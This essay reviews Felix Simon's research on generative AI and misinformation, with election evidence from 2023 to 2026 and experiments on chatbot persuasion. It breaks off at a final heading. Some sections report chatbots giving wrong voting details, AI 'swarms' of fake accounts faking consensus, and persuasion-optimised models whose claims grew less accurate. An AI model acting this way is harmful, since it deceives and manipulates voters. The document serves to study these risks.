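# Felix M. Simon's research on AI, the news and fears of misinformation

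## The 2023 argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown

Felix M. Simon is a communication researcher who studies how artificial intelligence affects the news and public debate. He is a research fellow at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, where he works on AI and digital news. According to the Reuters Institute's profile, *Dr Felix Simon*, he is a former journalist who has studied AI in the news since 2019. He wrote his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute on how AI affects the way news organisations produce and distribute news.

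In debates about AI, Simon is best known for *Misinformation reloaded?*, an essay of October 2023 that he wrote while still a doctoral student. In it, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video on request, and misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Sacha Altay studies misinformation at the University of Zurich, and Hugo Mercier, who supervised Altay's doctorate, is a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. The essay is a commentary with no new data, and much of its case rests on Altay and Mercier's earlier work on how little misinformation people consume and how hard people are to fool.

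Simon and his co-authors published their essay less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a press release at the time, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon (2023) said he hoped to bring some "healthy scepticism" to the debate about regulation. The essay quotes press warnings that generative AI would "trigger the next misinformation nightmare" and that people faced a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Simon and his co-authors sorted such warnings into four fears. They answered the first three, that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal, but not the fourth, that chatbots would produce falsehoods by accident.

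### Quantity: who wants misinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that AI has made misinformation easier to produce, but they deny that people will consume more of it as a result. They are responding to the fear that, because anyone can now produce falsehoods at almost no cost, ill-intentioned actors could "flood the zone" and drown out accurate reporting. They reason that extra supply raises consumption only if misinformation was scarce before or if people wanted some that they could not find. It was not scarce, because false stories were already cheap to make and rarely sit behind paywalls, and many go unnoticed. Unmet demand is also unlikely, because people have always been good at making up stories, and the details of a false story matter less to its audience than the broad narrative it supports. Limited attention also restricts consumption, since a false story has no effect until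 somebody sees it and AI does not give people more time to look.

Research on who consumes misinformation mostly supports the point about demand. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or have low trust in institutions, sees a lot. *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collects several examples. One fifth of Facebook users, those whose news was the most conservative, made up 62% of the exposure to fake news sources there. About 80% of the exposure to extremist channels on YouTube came from 6.3% of its users. Vaccine-sceptical sites made up 18% of the vaccine websites visited by people very hostile to vaccines, against 2% for people who liked vaccines. All of these people had access to the same internet. Conspiracy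 theories are likewise available everywhere online, but they are more popular in countries where corruption is worse.

The point about attention is weaker than it looks, because even if total attention is fixed, ranking algorithms on most platforms help determine how people divide it. As a rough guide, Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute about a third of the sorting of users into like-minded groups to algorithms and two thirds to users' own choices, which makes demand the larger factor but not the only one. They also cite research that followed people over time, in which belief in misinformation predicted lower trust in traditional media, and lower trust then predicted more exposure to misinformation. If that loop is real, the supply of misinformation creates some of its own demand, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

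### Quality: crude fakes already work

The second fear is that AI will make misinformation more convincing by giving it a professional tone, scientific-looking references and realistic pictures. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that, in experiments, such features have affected how credible people find an online source. But producers of misinformation could have polished their work long ago with tools such as Photoshop, which has existed for decades. If they did not, it may be because polish gets in the way of other aims, such as looking authentic or being easy to grasp. In 2023, journalists and fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that did not happen) than with cheapfakes, misleading material made without AI, such as a cropped photograph or an old video with a false caption.

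This observation describes 2023 and may not hold when making a convincing fake video takes no more effort than writing a false caption. It has held up so far, at least in that Scharfbillig and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed recent elections.

The essay next argues that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would rarely see the improved misinformation. It adds that AI can also improve reliable news, for instance by helping journalists with parts of their work. According to the essay, AI would shift the balance towards misinformation only if it raised the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news.

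### Where "20 to 100 times" comes from

This figure comes from *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022). The essay leaves out the calculation, which is short enough to reconstruct.

Let m be the share of misinformation in the news people consume. Suppose AI leads people to accept an extra b out of every hundred pieces of misinformation they meet, and an extra a out of every hundred pieces of reliable news. Across the whole news diet, accepted misinformation then grows by m × b and accepted reliable news by (1 − m) × a. Misinformation gains more only if

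b / a > (1 − m) / m.

The right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 at a share of 5% and 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 at a share of 1%. Rounding both up gives the essay's range.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier use 5% as their baseline for misinformation's share of the news people consume, test values from 1% to 10%, and call 1% to 5% realistic. They base this on studies that put misinformation at 0.7% to 6% of the online news diet in the United States, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in Britain.

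Acerbi and his co-authors asked a slightly different question: whether it is better to fight misinformation or to build trust in reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people who accept 60% of the reliable news they see and 30% of the misinformation. For every hundred pieces of news, they subtracted the accepted misinformation from the accepted reliable news, which gives a starting score of 57 − 1.5 = 55.5. Getting everyone to reject all misinformation adds 1.5 points, while raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% adds 0.95. They report the two as equally good, but with these parameters, matching the gain from rejecting all misinformation takes a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, which is still small enough to support their conclusion.

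However, the result depends heavily on m, and estimates of m vary a lot with what researchers count. Scharfbillig and colleagues put exposure at roughly 1% to 10% of civic and news content online, but at 10% to 30% for contentious topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. On Facebook in France between 2017 and 2021, untrustworthy websites received 23% of engagement.

| Share of misinformation (m) | What the share describes | Break-even ratio, (1 − m) / m |
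|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Online news diet in Britain | 999 |
| 1% | Online news diet in Germany | 99 |
| 5% | Baseline of Acerbi, Altay and Mercier | 19 |
| 10% | Highest value they tested | 9 |
| 23% | Facebook engagement in France, 2017–2021 | 3.3 |
| 30% | Upper estimate for contentious topics | 2.3 |

The Facebook row measures engagement rather than exposure, so it is only indicative. Still, "20 to 100 times" describes the average news diet in a few rich countries, and the ratio may be closer to two or three on the topics people worry about most. For someone whose news is half misinformation, the ratio is 1, so the margin no longer offers any protection.

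Most of the low estimates also count a story as misinformation only if it comes from an outlet known for false, deceptive or hyperpartisan news, which leaves out group chats, memes, politicians' statements and misleading stories in respectable papers. The omitted content can matter more than what the researchers counted. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) give the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nothing in the headline was technically false, but there was no evidence that the vaccine had killed him, and the story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an estimate that such accurate but misleading content contributed 46 times as much to vaccine hesitancy among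 American Facebook users as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false.

The calculation also treats every item as equally important. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that a single piece of misinformation might be extraordinarily damaging. They answer that reliable information could counter each such piece, so that accepting the correction would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. This works in principle, but the correction has to reach the same people, who often distrust whoever is issuing it.

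Another assumption is that AI will help reliable news at all. If a is zero, any gain for misinformation is a net loss. At a 5% share, though, the score would fall by only 3.5 points even if people believed every piece of misinformation they met. A fall of less than four percentage points in people's acceptance of *reliable* news would do just as much damage. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about general distrust than about gullibility. Some of the essay's critics have moved in that direction too. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) describe a growing use of misinformation to create uncertainty, alongside the older aim of persuading people.

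### The liar's dividend

AI might spread distrust through the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. For example, a politician caught on tape can claim that AI generated the recording.

Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that people don't need generative AI to dismiss real evidence as fake. Plausible fakes have been possible for decades, and people have long exploited that possibility. They cite Donald Trump, who questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" recording years before ChatGPT was released. They grant that there is limited evidence that the tactic can work for politicians, but argue that its success depends on partisanship and how much people already trust the person making the denial.

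That shows the tactic is old, but the reply does not really address whether AI makes it more effective. People more readily believe that a tape is fake when they have made a fake one at home. Prior trust may still matter more, as the essay suggests, but the essay offers no measurement comparing the two.

### Personalisation: the cost of reaching people

The third fear is about microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. A system that can imitate any style could in principle write a different lie for each voter.

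Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that generative AI makes messages cheaper to write but leaves the advertising systems that find and reach particular people largely unchanged, and reaching people was always the expensive part. Political microtargeting also has limited effects on most recipients, partly because many of them never pay attention to the message. AI might still improve the content of messages that do get through, but the evidence for this was mixed. Studies of advertisements matched to a person's personality found small effects at best, and these depended on context. Language models were also limited because they had no direct information about the user and could not represent the full range of people's preferences. Their argument rests on the general claim that persuasion is difficult, so political advertising has small effects whether or not it is targeted.

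The claim about delivery holds up well for advertising but less well for conversation. People choose to use a chatbot, so nobody has to pay to reach them, and they tell it about themselves, so it soon has the information that was missing according to the essay. Researchers had barely begun to measure the persuasive effect of such conversations in 2023, but they have since measured it directly.

### What the essay set aside

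In a footnote to the essay, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots posing as real people on social media might form relationships with users at scale and then feed them misinformation. They called the idea "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further.

They also left aside most of the fourth fear, false answers that chatbots give by accident. They wrote that such errors changed too quickly between versions to support general claims, and that GPT-4 already avoided many of its predecessors' mistakes. They expected chatbots to mislead some people with low online literacy, but saw no clear way for well-intentioned users' mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society. They thought publishers' own rules would plausibly keep most such errors out of the news. But a false answer can mislead the person who asked for it without spreading any further. That person is waiting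 for the reply, so they aren't protected by the scarcity of attention that leaves fake stories unread.

The largest gap is geographical, as Simon and his co-authors acknowledge. Nearly all their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so they could not rule out a larger effect elsewhere, whether negative or positive. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier had also warned that consumption of misinformation might not be low in the global south. Without a decent estimate of m for those countries, the break-even ratio cannot be calculated.

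Still, Simon and his two co-authors wanted to strengthen the institutions of journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, whose work they credited for the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies. They also worried that constantly telling people they can no longer believe anything could lower their trust in accurate news and draw attention away from other harms of generative AI, such as scams and non-consensual pornography.

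### Symptom or cause?

Much of the essay's argument depends on the view that people seek out misinformation because they are already distrustful or partisan. If so, a larger supply should change little. But if misinformation also makes people distrustful and partisan, even a modest increase could lead them to seek out more. Altay and Mercier have debated this with a group of psychologists in *American Psychologist*, though they discussed misinformation in general rather than AI.

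Ecker, Tay and colleagues opened the exchange with *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024). They rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on notable political or behavioural outcomes. They argued that, under reasonably inclusive definitions, its prevalence is not negligible and it does have causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours.

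Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agreed that people should not ignore misinformation and that it shapes the specific form of false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they argued that this does not mean misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. On their account, mistrust, polarisation and other attitudinal and structural conditions explain both why people consume and accept misinformation and why they behave as they do. In their view, widespread belief in misinformation is best understood as a symptom of other problems.

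Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) answered in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that misinformation can contribute to a social problem, which can in turn make people more inclined to believe misinformation. They added that any estimate of misinformation's total effect has to include both direct and indirect effects, and that the right policy depends on the behaviour, the context and the particular misinformation.

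The evidence partly supports each side. In their 2025 consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden and colleagues found that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, and noted that few studies measure behaviour directly. This is roughly the pattern Altay and Mercier would predict, and the statement is unlikely to be biased in their favour, since two of its signatories also signed the reply to them. Altay and Mercier would also predict a weak link between belief and behaviour. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) cites an average correlation of 0.17, which means that belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

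But a shared root cannot explain everything. The consensus statement also cites an Italian study which found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine lowered childhood immunisation rates. This is Altay and Mercier's own example, and here the misinformation does seem to have changed what parents did. The finding is less of a problem for the 2023 essay, which says that most misinformation never gets such wide exposure.

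Researchers from the two camps have also worked together on *Fractured Reality*. Altay is a co-author, and one of the two lead authors is Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote both of the *American Psychologist* papers on the other side. In it, Scharfbillig and colleagues call misinformation at once a cause, a mediator and a symptom of social harms, and reject the choice between symptom and cause as a false dichotomy. They add that structural conditions, such as trust in institutions and economic inequality, are often more important to address.

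## What was observed in elections from 2023 to 2026

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, so those elections were an early and very large test of the predictions about AI. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed them in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They concluded that people had overestimated the influence of generative AI, and that older factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, had mattered much more.

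Simon and Altay's 2025 essay answers six arguments. Three of them, about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, were the focus of the 2023 essay. The other three are that chatbots will give voters wrong or one-sided answers, that realistic fakes will leave people unsure what is real, and that people will form bonds with AI systems which can then sway them. The 2023 essay dealt with these in short replies and a footnote.

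Simon and Altay write that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but not subtler ones. They reason that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would have been signs of it, such as results far from the polls or odd patterns in voter engagement. They add that campaigns rarely used AI for political persuasion in 2024, which limits how much it could have persuaded voters.

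Comparing polls with election results can reveal only big effects. Polls often miss by a few points, so nobody would notice a one-point shift, although it could decide a close race. If a fake changed people's minds weeks before the vote, later polls would already include the change and would match the result.

### Counting the fakes

Much of the evidence consists of counts. In India, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) collected two million WhatsApp messages and examined those that had gone viral. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, listed viral cases of AI disinformation around the British, French and EU elections. Meta reported on its own platforms, and the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts on its own work. In the United States, the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit, collected examples of election misinformation. Simon and Altay also cite an estimate from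 fact-checks in Bangladesh.

| Election or platform | What was counted | AI-made items |
|---|---|---|
| India, 2024 | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen (about 1%) |
| UK, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and France, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| Meta's platforms, 2024 elections | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
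| Logically Facts, 2024 | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% (about 23) |
| US, 2024 | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |

The British and European figures don't include the total number of viral falsehoods, so we can't calculate what share used AI. The percentages aren't strictly comparable either, because each organisation chose its items differently. Still, they all support the same conclusion. The News Literacy Project found that by far the most common trick was taking a genuine image or quotation out of context, and a South African study found mostly false headlines, fraud allegations and misplaced images. Both findings fit the 2023 essay's point about cheapfakes.

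Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. Half weren't deceptive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. In Argentina, both main candidates in 2023 used AI to make flattering pictures of themselves and unflattering ones of their opponent, most of them labelled or too obviously fake to fool anyone. Indian campaigns made deepfakes of dead politicians, but they also used AI to translate speeches in a country with more than 22 languages.

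### What a count can't show

Fact-checkers' counts of AI fakes leave out those they don't recognise as AI-made. If they recognise a fraction d of the AI-made items among the falsehoods they examine and file the rest as ordinary fakes, an observed share s means a true share of s / d. Meta's 1% would become 2% if checkers recognised half of the AI items, and 10% if they recognised one in ten. AI would account for most of the misinformation only if they had missed about 98% of the AI items, which is hard to believe of 2024, when many fakes were still clumsy. But the formula only covers items that somebody already suspects, so it leaves out fakes so convincing that nobody sends them to a fact-checker.

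Most counts rely on public posts, so they can also miss what circulates in private channels. The Indian study is valuable because it looked inside WhatsApp. Telephone calls leave even fewer traces. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, up to 20,000 voters received calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. A list of cases counts all these calls as one item, with the same weight as a meme.

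People can also exploit the existence of AI without using it, by claiming that real images are fake. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris were fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had been there. Counts of AI content exclude such cases because the photographs are real. Simon and Altay still doubt that AI adds much to this liar's dividend, but they cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

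Most importantly, the number of AI fakes in an election does not measure their effect on votes, because thousands could change nothing while a single one could matter.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the hardest case for the sceptics. Two days before the vote, a fake audio recording went viral that suggested the leading pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. There was little time to correct it, and his pro-Russian rival, Robert Fico, won. Some commentators called the election the first to be swung by deepfakes.

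Simon and Altay reply that the recording's effect is unclear. They argue that deep social divisions, distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both why it spread and why Fico won. They follow Nadal and Jančárik (2024), who called the deepfake election story "reductive" because it leaves out the public demand for Fico's message.

That explains how Fico could have won without the recording. But the recording may still have swayed some voters, since one would expect such a fake to work on a distrustful public. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead, which would be a large margin for one clip to produce in two days. Nobody can rerun the election without the recording, so its effect will probably remain unknown. The case does show that a fake can reach a national audience just before a vote.

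### Virality and invented crowds

The counts measure how common AI misinformation is, while Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) studied how far it spreads. They analysed 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to posts. AI-generated misinformation was more likely to go viral than other misinformation, though it was slightly less believable. It was also more often entertaining and more positive in tone. Simon and Altay cite the study for the finding on entertainment but don't mention the one on virality, which fits poorly with their remark that it is unclear why AI content would outperform other content. The entertainment may explain the virality, since people share funny things without believing them. That would make the virality less worrying for elections, but the finding still weakens the claim that additional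 misinformation simply goes unseen.

A more serious objection is about content that nobody would flag. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. Each agent runs an account that looks like an ordinary person's, and together they can fake a consensus. People reasonably treat agreement among many strangers as evidence, because the strangers seem to have reached their views separately. If one operator controls a thousand accounts, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion, but readers can't tell that the accounts share an operator.

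Several of the sceptics' arguments do not cover this. The posts need not contain any false statements, so fact-checkers have nothing to count. Readers who trust familiar news outlets may still be influenced by what their neighbours appear to think. Simon and Altay answer worries about manipulation partly by noting that platforms frequently detect and publicise large influence operations, but this does not show how many go undetected.

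However, Schroeder and colleagues warn of a danger but don't document an election in which it occurred. They write that the ultimate impact of swarms "is not predetermined". American intelligence agencies judged in September 2024 that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Fake accounts need followers before anyone sees them, so scarce attention limits swarms too. The threat may be greater where independent media are weaker, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for Africa.

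Something like the swarm has since appeared on a small scale. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories under their names. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives aimed the stories at small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of them. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can polish a message but can do little to make its source more trustworthy, and the operatives relied on the credibility of real outlets for that.

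### The US midterms of 2026

By 2026, one premise of the 2025 essay no longer held in the United States, because campaigns had started using AI for persuasion on a large scale. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total by early September at 164 ads or more and just under $80 million. Republican candidates and their supporters sponsored 80% of these ads, and 69% carried no notice that they used AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a higher spending total in late October. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a count by Poynter, a journalism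 institute, that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

That multiple implies campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, so little that trackers probably missed some. The 2026 figures are also undercounts, because advertisers have no federal duty to disclose AI. All ad spending in the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). The AI ads that trackers identified therefore made up less than 3% of the total.

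Many of the ads were attacks. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card among their images. In Texas, a conservative nonprofit released several AI-made ads against James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the ads skewed his words and positions. Simon and Altay had this kind of behaviour in mind when they blamed politicians more than technology. But they had also treated reach as the main limit on AI misinformation, and a well-funded campaign can buy reach.

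The $187 million paid for that reach. AI does not lower that price, but it lets a campaign fabricate scenes more cheaply.

In October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was yet to be seen, and it can't be measured from spending totals. Earlier research gives some reason to expect a small effect. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the effects on turnout were small. These experiments predate convincing AI video, so they didn't test whether fabricated scenes of an opponent persuade voters.

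### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters now also ask AI systems about elections. In February 2024, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked five AI models about the US election and found that the answers were often inaccurate and sometimes harmful. Tests of three chatbots before that year's European elections gave similar results. Simon and his Reuters Institute colleagues Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen got somewhat better answers about the British general election.

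The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims. But most of them could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

A chatbot can probably reject a famous conspiracy theory more easily than it can get the practical details of voting right. Writers have debunked the best-known theories many times, and those debunkings remain accurate, but registration deadlines and polling places vary by location and change between elections.

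The usual sceptical argument also would not cover an error about such a detail. Simon and Altay compare a chatbot's mistake to a mistaken remark by a friend, which people check against what they already believe and which rarely changes their politics. But few people have prior beliefs about a registration deadline that would help them spot a wrong date. Somebody who trusts that date can lose their vote even if their political views stay the same. Simon and Altay sensibly suggest that companies give chatbots fixed answers to especially important questions, such as when election day is.

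It is unclear how many voters encounter such errors. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, but the survey predates the midterms by two years and does not show how many people asked a chatbot where or when to vote.

### Why the alarm keeps returning

Simon and Altay see the fear about AI and elections as another round of what the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) called the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which a new technology appears, people and institutions overreact, and research on its effects arrives late. Radio and Photoshop went through something similar. Simon and Altay also give reasons why the alarm about AI was so loud. Technology companies gain when people think their products are powerful. Computer scientists dominate the debate, though they aren't necessarily experts on voters. Bold claims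 attract attention and funding. Politicians like to be seen acting, and to act before a technology becomes entrenched. Simon and Altay grant that some people have good reason to be alarmed because they have watched digital tools do harm in fragile democracies.

Simon and Altay think the alarm is itself harmful. It distracts people from other abuses of AI, as the 2023 essay had warned, and from older threats to elections, such as voter intimidation and purges of the electoral roll. It may also lead to broad laws that restrict legitimate speech. Tech Policy Press shares this worry and quotes Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". People who constantly hear that AI corrupts elections may also stop trusting the results, though the evidence for this is thin. A survey during the 2024 US campaign found that people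 who followed more news about AI worried more about AI misinformation, but worried people may read more about it. Simon and Altay also say that any such effect will be small, as they must to be consistent if they think media effects are small in general.

Linzer and Harper (2025), who argue for precaution in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024 but warn that this "should not be mistaken for stability". The jump in AI advertising two years later supports that warning as it applies to AI's use, but not to its harms. Simon and Altay themselves suggest that such warnings may have helped to keep 2024 calm by making companies and officials more careful. They also concede that overreacting may, on average, do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

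That concession matters most for measures that have few drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be small, such as giving voters a fixed, correct answer about election day or labelling an invented scene in an ad. A sweeping ban on misleading AI content is harder to justify this way, because governments could use it against their critics whether or not deepfakes ever swing an election.

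## What experiments show about AI persuasion

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier treated it as unproven that AI would make content more persuasive. The elections that followed couldn't settle the question, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the AI content. Experiments avoid this problem by using a control group. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a political statement, randomly assign them a persuasive message or an unrelated one, and then ask them again. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a clear gap between them at the end must come from the persuasive message.

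Other studies ask people how persuasive a message seems. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay point out that such ratings give much larger effects than measured changes in attitude, partly because people rate a message more favourably when they already agree with it. Someone who already wants a higher minimum wage may call an argument for it compelling without changing their view. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it classed political persuasion by its o1 model as a "medium risk".

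### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured attitude change in three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In total, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

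Hackenburg and his co-authors report effects in percentage points, meaning points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. An effect of 10 means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in the control group, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

A 200-word message written by an AI model shifted people's views by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 10. The table shows how much each change to the set-up added.

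| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
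| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The second, third and fourth rows concern post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training on text. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training. For the persuasion training, the researchers taught a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the user's opinion most, and the chatbot then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, so a campaign or a foreign government doesn't need the largest models to be this persuasive.

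The last row supports Simon's argument. Models that had details such as a person's age, party and initial opinion were barely more persuasive than models without them, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Simon and Altay had already cited an earlier experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals worked no better than generic ones. But a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the user types, so the 0.4 points measure only what extra data add to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. The result is therefore less reassuring about chatbots than about the use of voter profiles.

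The result in the first row counts against Simon's argument. The 2023 essay relied on the general claim that persuasion is difficult, and if that is true, one would not expect a nine-minute chat to shift political attitudes by 10 points.

### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims and rated 81% as accurate. They did most of the checking with another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When they prompted the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

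The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts quickly gets more of them wrong.

Simon and Altay had hoped that the truth would have an advantage in AI persuasion. They cite an experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of false conspiracy theories but did not reduce their belief in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Their participants also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the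 feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

### Against campaign ads and champion debaters

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a method campaigns already use, videos of human advocates, in two American experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. In the second, campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a chatbot. Simon and Altay relied on this work when they wrote in 2025 that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages.

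That conclusion is now out of date, at least in survey experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the ad, but the ad's figure is an estimate carried over from the 2025 study because a technical fault had replaced the ad with a blank page. The only direct comparison is therefore with one video about one issue.

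Different prompts, as well as better models, may explain the change. In 2025 Chen's team based its prompts on the training of door-to-door canvassers, with plenty of listening and rapport. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors found that a prompt in this style did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In 2026 Chen's team used plain or fact-heavy prompts, and the chatbots wrote more than twice as much as in 2025. The fact-heavy prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the link between facts and persuasion is less general than the British experiments suggest.

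In the hardest test of human persuaders so far, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set AI models against ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points on the 0–100 scale and beat the canvassers by 5.9.

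Speed seems to explain most of the AI models' advantage over human debaters. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. This makes superhuman rhetoric a less likely explanation, though chatbots in ordinary use would not normally be limited in this way.

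### From opinions to actions, and how long it lasts

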